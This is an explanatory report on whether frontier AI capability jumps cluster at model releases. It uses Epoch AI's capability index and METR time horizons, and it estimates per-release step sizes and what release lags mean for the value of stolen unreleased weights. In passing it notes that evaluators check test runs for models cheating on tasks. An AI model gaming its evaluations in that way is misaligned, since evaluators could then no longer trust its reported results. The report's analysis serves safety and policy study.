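# Do AI capability jumps cluster at frontier model releases? Step changes, release delays and the theft value of unreleased models

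## How models are made, released and scored

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A thief would want the weights because anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. Most leading developers keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download.

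Companies launch each new frontier model on a set date, with a new name and scores well above the previous model's. That pattern suggests that capability arrives in a few large steps. If it does, and if companies keep each improved model internal for weeks or months before launch, a copy stolen just after a step would be worth far more than one stolen just before it. If capability instead grows a little every week, a thief who steals a model a month too early misses about a month of progress.

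In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the non-profit evaluator METR pointed out that many developers' safety policies, and much outside testing, aimed to make a model safe and its weights secure before public release. METR thought this inadequate because a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have since gone some way towards addressing this problem. All three call on developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues.

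### From training run to launch

The first stage of making a model is pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network a very large collection of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training, partly so that a hardware fault does not wipe out the run. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

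Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train the model further on examples from a particular field and then reward it for good answers, a method known as reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. Reasoning models are part of this shift. They learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

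A model can be "finished" in several senses. A developer may complete pretraining in one month, have a usable assistant the next, and keep raising its scores until the week of launch. It may also post-train the same base model again and sell the result under a new name. A release lag is the time between an internal milestone and general availability, so it means little unless the milestone is specified.

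Evaluation overlaps with post-training and continues after it. Developers test models for skill and for danger, and sometimes let outsiders do the same. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model on its main set of tasks. Staff set up access, find a software harness that suits the model, launch about a thousand runs, and then look for cases where the model cheated.

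Meanwhile, the developer's own staff and systems often start using the model, a stage called internal deployment. Maheshwari and colleagues say this stage lasts weeks or months, and that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models then go through a stage of limited access, when selected customers or testers can use them, before general release. Developers keep fine-tuning models after release, so one model name may refer to different sets of weights over time.

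Outsiders can put a firm date only on the end of this sequence.

| Event | What exists by then | Can outsiders normally date it? |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | A base model and a series of checkpoints | Only if the developer discloses it |
| Post-training | A succession of improved versions | Rarely; the stage has no clear end |
| First internal use | A version that staff and internal systems run | Only if the developer discloses it, usually afterwards |
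| Limited access | A version in the hands of selected users | Usually, from an announcement |
| General release | A version open to everyone | Yes, to the day |

Developers occasionally reveal that an internal model exists by announcing something it did. In July 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model therefore existed by then, but the result does not show when its training ended. Invited assessors see more, but they cannot always share what they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

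### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a step change in AI capability requires a scale that outlasts any single benchmark, or standard set of test problems. The best models answer nearly every question on most benchmarks within a few years, sometimes within months, and earlier models would have scored zero on a benchmark hard enough for today's models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by combining many benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. No model has taken every test, but enough models have taken overlapping ones for a statistical fit to place all the models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI, where three of the five authors worked, publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

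The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. Its core is one formula:

chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, which is its ECI score, and b is the benchmark's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the expected score rises with ability along an S-shaped curve.

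Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different discriminations. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a discrimination of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has one of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Its expected score is σ(0.21 × 4.6) ≈ σ(0.97) ≈ 72% on ARC-AGI and σ(0.08 × 4.6) ≈ σ(0.37) ≈ 59% on WeirdML. For a model with an ECI of 145, the expected scores are 48% on ARC-AGI and 49% on WeirdML.

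The same five-point rise in ability adds 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI but 10 on WeirdML, so a company that reports ARC-AGI in its launch announcement will appear to have made a bigger leap than one that reports WeirdML. The score barely changes when ability is already well above a benchmark's level. By the same formula, a rise from 170 to 175 would add less than half a percentage point on ARC-AGI. These differences are a good reason to distrust any claim of a jump or a plateau that rests on one benchmark.

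The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore have no error bars, while every other model has a 90% interval for its position relative to them. Only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index began, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, the other measure explained here.

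Epoch AI refits the whole ECI as results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it, and the measured size of a step between models can change too. A model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. This rule is most restrictive for frontier models, because a very strong model may have too few scores below 90%.

The bigger simplification is reducing a model's ability to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The fit still predicted most scores well, so a single number is defensible for general capability. But a release that improved sharply in one field, such as computer security, could barely change the ECI.

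### The METR time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software work, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took people about 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, one of the longest tasks, took 8 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or an estimate where no usable timing exists.

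Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a logistic curve goes through the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

The length of the task is t, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This is the same formula as the ECI's, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the difficulty here comes from a measured time, whereas the ECI infers it from the models' results.

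Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These two values determine the whole curve, and they imply that the model would succeed about a third of the time on two-hour tasks and a fifth of the time on four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

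Estimates of a single model's horizon are very uncertain. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the method's limits from METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors reported having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon. Even so, the same author saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

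Equal multiples of a time horizon do not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore gets from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some past jumps in the horizon may therefore have reflected less progress than they seemed to.

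METR's time horizons measure the speed of progress over years much better than the size of a single jump. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but single horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people.

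When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new tasks include some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

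### Level shifts, slope changes and the release-day staircase

Neither measure uses dates in its calculation. Dates matter only when someone plots the results, as Nguyen and Fithian stress for the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues plotted each model at the date its developer first announced it, and METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. A chart of AI progress therefore shows progress by launch date, and an upward step can reflect quite different development histories.

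A level shift is a one-off rise above the previous trend. Suppose a laboratory gains one point a month, finds a training method that adds eight points at once, then goes back to gaining one point a month. Its new trend line runs parallel to the old one, eight points higher. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. If the laboratory instead went from gaining one point a month to gaining two, there would be no sudden jump, but the gap between its score and the old trend would keep growing.

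After eight months, both laboratories are 16 points above where they started. If each releases a single model then, outsiders cannot tell which laboratory had the level shift and which had the slope change. A later release can distinguish them. After six more months, the laboratory with the level shift has gained 22 points in total, and the one with the slope change has gained 28. Real changes can combine a level shift with a slope change. When Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked for a break in the trend, one of its candidate fits gave reasoning models both a new starting level and a new slope.

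Noise makes this even harder. Ho and colleagues tested an automatic detector of slope changes on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of the simulated histories with no acceleration.

A step can also appear on the chart without any sudden gain in capability. For example, a laboratory might gain exactly one ECI point a month and release its best model every six months, on the day it is ready.

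| Month | Best internal model | Best public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, launch | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| 2 | 142 | 140 | 2 |
| 4 | 144 | 140 | 4 |
| 6, just before launch | 146 | 140 | 6 |
| 6, launch | 146 | 146 | 0 |
| 9 | 149 | 146 | 3 |
| 12, just before launch | 152 | 146 | 6 |
| 12, launch | 152 | 152 | 0 |

The public score stays flat between releases and then jumps six points every six months. If the laboratory released every three months, each jump would be half as large and progress would be just as fast. Competition also makes jumps smaller in the frontier record, the sequence of models that each had the best score of any model when released. If three equally good laboratories each released every six months, staggered two months apart, the best public score would rise by two points every two months.

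If there is also a release lag of two months, the model launched in month 6 is the one the laboratory had in month 4. The public steps are still six points high and six months apart, but the gap between internal and public scores now runs from two points just after a launch to eight just before the next, and its average rises from three points to five. More generally, with a pace of r points a month, an interval of T months between launches and a lag of L months, the gap runs from rL to r(L + T). The dates of internal milestones matter because public scores alone are not enough to work out L.

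How much a thief gains by waiting depends on the laboratory's history. In the steady laboratory, weights copied in month 5 are one point worse than weights copied in month 6. A launch there narrows the thief's lead because the public gets access to a better model. In the laboratory with the level shift, copies made a day before and a day after the discovery differ by about eight points, whenever the launch comes.

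One rough check is to compare each step with the wait before it. Steady work produces steps in proportion to the time since the last release, so a step much too big for its wait suggests something other than steady work. Epoch AI also prepared its data in several ways to guard against the staircase. One version carries the best score forward each day until a better model comes out, which reproduces the staircase. Another draws a straight line from each record-setting model to the next, so that more frequent launches don't by themselves look like faster progress. The straight line assumes steady progress between launches, though. If a company's models leapt ahead in the second month of a six-month wait, this version would spread the leap evenly over all six months.

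## What trend lines across many models show

One new model can beat the old trend by luck, or because a benchmark suits it. A line fitted through many releases averages out much of that noise, but it also makes individual releases harder to distinguish. It works best for finding changes that affected the whole field, and the records since 2022 contain one strong candidate for such a change, in 2024.

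### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures of capability. One was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. Another was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. Epoch AI built the other two. Its mathematics index applies the ECI's formula to individual questions, from competition problems to research-level ones. Its WeirdML V2 index does the same for a newer version of the machine-learning benchmark, and corrects for lucky guesses and for questions where full marks are impossible.

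Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Form | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | One constant pace throughout |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line that bends once | At most one change of pace |
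| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A rising pace, with the exponent left free |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | A score that becomes infinite on a finite date |

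Only the reasoning split allows the score to jump. The other seven curves can bend but have no gaps. If any curve other than the global line does best, there is evidence of acceleration. There is evidence of a step only if the reasoning split also does better than the smooth accelerating curves.

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to releases up to June 2024 and predicted the rest, then repeated this after adding each subsequent release. It recorded the typical error for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having decided beforehand that the 6-month window would be the main test. It then reran the comparison, leaving out individual observations or, for the daily data, blocks of days. Any curve that beat the winner in at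 least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers. Epoch AI describes this last step as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

Every analysis used four versions of the data. One contained every model that beat all earlier ones, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were the daily staircase and straight-line versions described earlier.

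An accelerating pace predicted later results better than a constant one on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The best curve across all three measures was the reasoning split, which had a one-time jump for reasoning models and then a pace two to three times as fast as that of other models. The main conclusions held in all four versions of the data. On any one measure, however, several smooth accelerating curves also did well. The split also had an advantage because it used Epoch AI's labels for which models were reasoning models. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so in a step.

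WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not targeted in their recent reinforcement learning. The second is that only about a year of WeirdML V2 data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a break in the trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which converts results on the benchmark into a time horizon, likewise found that one curve fitted well from June 2023 to February 2026. However, it had no ground truth for its human completion times, and it adds little independent support because it uses the same benchmark.

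### The 2024 break in the ECI

In September 2026 Epoch AI refitted the two lines to newer scores. This time it left out models from before 2023 and started the slower line at GPT-4. The line through the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year, while the line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models rises by about 14.

On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. The two lines imply a level shift of 4.7 points, which is roughly nine months of progress at the slower pace or four months at the faster one.

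Epoch AI also drew a band around each line, meant to contain the next record-setting model with 90% probability. It refitted the line to 500 randomly resampled versions of the index to account for uncertainty in the scores. It then added the usual scatter of models around the line to each refit, using Student's t-distribution to allow for the small number of models. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the combined predictions.

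In early June 2026 the reasoning line was at 162.0, with a band from 158.9 to 166.9. A new model could have scored nearly five points above the line, about four months ahead of the trend, without leaving the band. All 13 record-setting models were within about 2.2 points of the line, and the furthest, GPT-5 Pro, was below it. The public record since September 2024 shows no sign of a second break, although a jump worth two or three months of progress would be hard to tell from ordinary scatter.

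Epoch AI counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven it picked out by hand: OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It counted every later model as reasoning. This rule doesn't distort the faster line, which depends only on record-setting models, but it ends the slower line too early. In July 2025 Alibaba released separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of its Qwen3-235B model. The Instruct version scored 139.0, above GPT-4.5's 137.6, so a finer sorting would have extended the slower line.

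The slower line's slope of six points a year also averages two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus raised the non-reasoning record only to 126.5. Over the following twelve months that record rose by 11 points. Much of the acceleration had begun before anyone outside OpenAI could use a reasoning model.

During the overlap, the best reasoning model led other models by 6.6 points in September 2024 and by 5.0 points at the end of February 2025. A level shift would produce a lead like this, which appears at once and then stays roughly constant. If reasoning models had only a faster pace, their lead should have started near zero and grown. The evidence is thin, since the overlap lasted less than six months and most of these scores have 90% intervals several points wide. Still, it suggests that reasoning models brought a real jump, and that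 the faster pace was already partly under way.

### Why the date of the break moves

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI did not separate reasoning models from others. It covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, fitting two lines that met at each date. The best fit rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, with 90% intervals of 6 to 11 and 13 to 18. Epoch AI then compared the two-line fit with a single line on 2,000 resampled datasets, using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the other.

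The best break date was 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The whole interval falls before the first reasoning model. Much of this gap comes from the method, so it is weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a jump, so the closest fit bends before the jump and climbs steeply through it. Extending the September lines backwards shows the size of the effect, because they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. The speed-up among non-reasoning models during 2024 also makes the break date earlier.

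The results also depend on the choice of data. The earlier analysis included models from late 2021 and 2022, when the record was rising quickly, so it found a faster early pace than the September update did. Epoch AI warns that pre-2023 scores have very wide uncertainty intervals. When it applied the same method to METR's time horizon, the break came in October 2024 and the speed-up was only 40%.

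A break date from such a fit is therefore weak evidence about any particular launch. The methods all show the public frontier moving faster after 2024 than in the year or so after GPT-4, but they give different months for the change.

### METR's doubling time

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR, an exponential trend fitted those data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models (METR, 2026). The table shows how the doubling time changed, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

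| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with old measurements for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The pace rises over time in both columns, but comparing them shows that some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 depends on the task set. Switching to the new set lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR also had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

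ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data and found almost the same doubling time, but pointed out a possible bias that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the measured doubling time would be wrong.

The ECI implies a pace broadly similar to METR's. If the index rises 14 points a year and five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, as they did in the index's early days, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, or about 130 days. This is close to METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 but longer than its estimate since 2024.

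Kinniment and colleagues reported in an update on 20 November 2026 that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Results were weaker on work that is hard to score automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A doubling time for checkable tasks therefore does not necessarily hold for choosing a research direction, where success may be slow to confirm and reinforcement learning is harder to apply.

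### Can an index reveal a jump?

Neither measure has a natural unit of capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the ECI to IQ, because in both cases the statistical model determines how far apart the scores are. Another S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark results equally well but space the models differently. The time horizon is measured in hours of human work, but each extra hour doesn't necessarily represent the same gain in capability. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which have horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, that one upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI.

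This objection weakens any claim that progress "more than doubled", since the ratio of 14 to 6 holds only in ECI points. It weakens the claim of a jump less, because stretching the scale would not change the order of the scores or the release dates. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model scored higher until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. Error bars make that lead uncertain, but it does not depend on how much capability a point represents.

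Lewis also doubts that the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. These benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with discriminations about 1.5 times those of older ones. As more of them enter the index, "general capability" may increasingly mean skill at reasoning tasks, which would make reasoning models appear further ahead of other models.

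Something similar could happen in METR's measurements, which use a group of very short software tasks and a group of longer ones. A long task contains many small steps, so a slight improvement in each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Steady progress would then appear to speed up as models moved from the short group to the long one. METR fits a single slope per model across both groups, which cannot correct for this.

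This explanation is open to doubt. The ECI's formula already gives each benchmark its own discrimination, so benchmarks with higher discrimination bend the trend only if the benchmarks also depart from the S-shape the formula assumes. Lewis thinks they do, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is also evidence against the explanation. In METR's original measurements, the best horizon rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 to about 30 minutes in October 2024, almost entirely within that stretch. Those gains took little extra ability, so the chart exaggerates progress before reasoning models and understates the later acceleration. The WeirdML V2 result doesn't settle the question, because Lewis would expect no bend on a single benchmark with low discrimination, and Epoch AI has its own explanations for the result.

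Epoch AI acknowledges that the three accelerating measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming. AI laboratories have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically, so the speed-up may be weaker elsewhere. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons, and found that models do worse on messier tasks.

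Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. A constant gap would leave the rate of progress unchanged, but Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. This finding covers only four months at one company, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, but it is still a reason not to convert ECI points directly into useful work.

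Even if the 2024 break is real, its cause is hard to isolate. Epoch AI notes that three changes arrived within a few months of each other: models began to write out long chains of reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models used more computing power to answer each question. The last change matters for theft because a thief would have to supply that computing power to get the full benefit of the jump.

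More frequent launches could also look like an acceleration. If the steady laboratory described earlier switched from launching every six months to every two, its average public score would rise by two points with no change in the pace of research. A curve fitted to the step-shaped record of public scores would show a burst of progress. Epoch AI still found an acceleration using straight-line interpolation, which largely avoids this problem. It also calculated prediction errors by day as well as by release, so that months with many launches did not dominate the comparison.

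### Public trends and unreleased models

Interpolation does not correct for release lag. At 14 points a year, a two-month lag puts the public trend line 2.3 points below the internal one, and a six-month lag puts it 7 points below. The slope is the same in both cases.

A change in the release lag alters the slope of the public trend line. If developers cut the lag from six months to two over a year, the public would see sixteen months of progress in twelve. But shorter lags cannot explain the whole acceleration. To turn a true pace of 6 points a year into a public pace of 14, the lag would have to shrink by 16 months every year. Over the 21 months that the reasoning line covers, it would have to shrink by 28 months, which is possible only if developers were holding models back for more than two years at the start.

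The record is also a poor guide to progress at any single company. Of the 13 reasoning models on Epoch AI's faster line, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. A jump in capability inside Anthropic would not affect the line until Anthropic released a model that beat everyone else's. Epoch AI's September dataset has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, although METR had added an early version to its own chart in May. Detecting such a jump requires a company's own series of scores, such as the internal index Anthropic used to test its models for a change of slope.

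Claude Fable 5 set the public record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in the dataset had beaten it by 1 September, when the trend line was at about 165.2. The 2.7-point gap could mean that progress had slowed, that the next launch was not yet due, or that a developer was already using a better model internally. Trend fits can provide evidence for a field-wide level shift or slope change in 2024, but they cannot show which of these three possibilities explains the gap.

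## How large each release's step was

A release's step size is its ECI score minus the best score of any earlier model. Dividing the step size by the earlier pace of progress converts it to months, so a six-month step puts the public frontier at the level the earlier trend would have reached six months later. The research group AI Impacts used this conversion in its work on sudden jumps in the history of technology. The scores come from Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, but the step sizes and conversions were calculated for this report.

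Epoch AI's two fitted lines give a pace of 6.4 points a year (0.53 a month) for non-reasoning models and 14.2 points a year (1.18 a month) for reasoning models.

### GPT-4 and the flat year after it

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scores 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The only earlier models in the table are Meta's LLaMA family, which came out 18 days before. The largest of them, LLaMA-65B, scores 109.7, so GPT-4's nominal step is 16.5 points.

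LLaMA-65B is a poor baseline because it was not the best model at the time. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous main model, would be fairer, but the table has no version of it from before GPT-4. GPT-4's step is 13.2 points over the June 2023 version, which scores 113.0, and 8.0 points over the November 2023 version, which scores 118.2. OpenAI had time to improve both versions after GPT-4 came out, so these steps may be too small, while the step measured from LLaMA-65B is probably too large.

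The earlier pace is just as uncertain, because the table starts in January 2023 and Epoch AI considers GPT-4 the first true frontier model in it. The nearest substitute is the 8.3 points a year from Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which went back to late 2021. At that pace, 13.2 points is about 19 months of progress, though GPT-4's score helped to set the pace. The intervals do support a real jump, since the bottom of GPT-4's interval is 3 points above the top of the June GPT-3.5's.

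METR's time horizon may show a smaller jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than the 13.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At Epoch AI's early rate of about five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, 13.2 points would be about 2.6 doublings, a sixfold rise. METR originally put GPT-4's horizon at about 5 minutes, so the two measures would agree if GPT-3.5's were about 48 seconds. But GPT-4's horizon fell when METR switched to its newer tasks. If GPT-3.5's stayed the same, the switch would shrink the jump by 0.6 to 1.2 doublings, or 3 to 6 ECI points.

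For almost a year after GPT-4's release, no model in the table scored higher. OpenAI's June 2023 update to GPT-4 scored 121.9, and the first GPT-4 Turbo scored 126.0. The best model from any other company in 2023 was Anthropic's Claude Instant, at 121.1. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the record on 29 February 2024 with 126.5.

That 0.3-point margin is much smaller than the error bars, so the date on which another model overtook GPT-4 is uncertain. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0 in June 2024, is just inside the top of GPT-4's interval. On the central scores, GPT-4's lead was by far the longest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put it at roughly a year, and the second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months.

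The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats the long lead as a measure of how far ahead GPT-4 was at launch, since rival laboratories needed that long to match it. The plateau after the launch also offset much of the jump. If GPT-4 arrived 19 months ahead of the earlier trend and the record then stood still for nearly 12 months, the public frontier was only about 7 months ahead of that trend when Claude 3 Opus appeared.

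### The first reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. The smaller model, o1-mini, scores 136.6, and o1-preview scores 135.8. The best earlier score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, so o1-mini's step was 6.6 points. That is about 12 months of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models, and it came 84 days after the previous record.

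The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini was between 3 and 8 points, or 6 to 15 months of progress at the slower pace. This range comes entirely from o1-mini's interval of 133.0 to 138.0, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score has no error bars.

The size of o1-mini's step in months depends more on the pace used for comparison than on the error bars. Epoch AI fitted its slower line partly to models that came out after o1-mini, so 6.4 points a year isn't strictly the rate before o1-mini. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose at 3.0 points a year, and at that pace the step equals 27 months of progress. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out less than four months apart, it rose at 11.4 points a year, and the step equals 7 months. "About a year" is a reasonable middle value, but it should be quoted with the pace used to calculate it.

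OpenAI released the full o1 on 17 December 2024. It scores 142.7, which is 6.0 points above the previous record and equals 11 months of progress at the slower pace. In the six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, the record rose by 12.7 points, or about two years of progress at that pace.

This could be counted as one jump or two, since a company can split one advance across two releases by launching a small or early version of a new kind of model a few months before the full version. If OpenAI had held everything back until December, o1 would have beaten the best model then available, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (135.2), by 7.5 points, the largest step since GPT-4.

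### Twelve steps from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5

Twelve models broke the record between o1-mini and the end of Epoch AI's table. The table also gives Epoch AI's 90% band at each release date.

| Model | Release date | Days since last record | ECI | Epoch AI's band | Step | Months at slower pace | Months at faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.7 | 137.6–144.2 | 6.0 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
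| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 104 | 144.6 | 142.1–148.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 | 147.1 | 142.8–148.9 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 55 | 147.5 | 145.1–151.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 58 | 150.0 | 147.4–153.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 61 | 150.3 | 149.8–156.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 42 | 153.1 | 151.4–157.9 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
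| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | 155.1 | 152.3–158.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | 156.2 | 154.4–161.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
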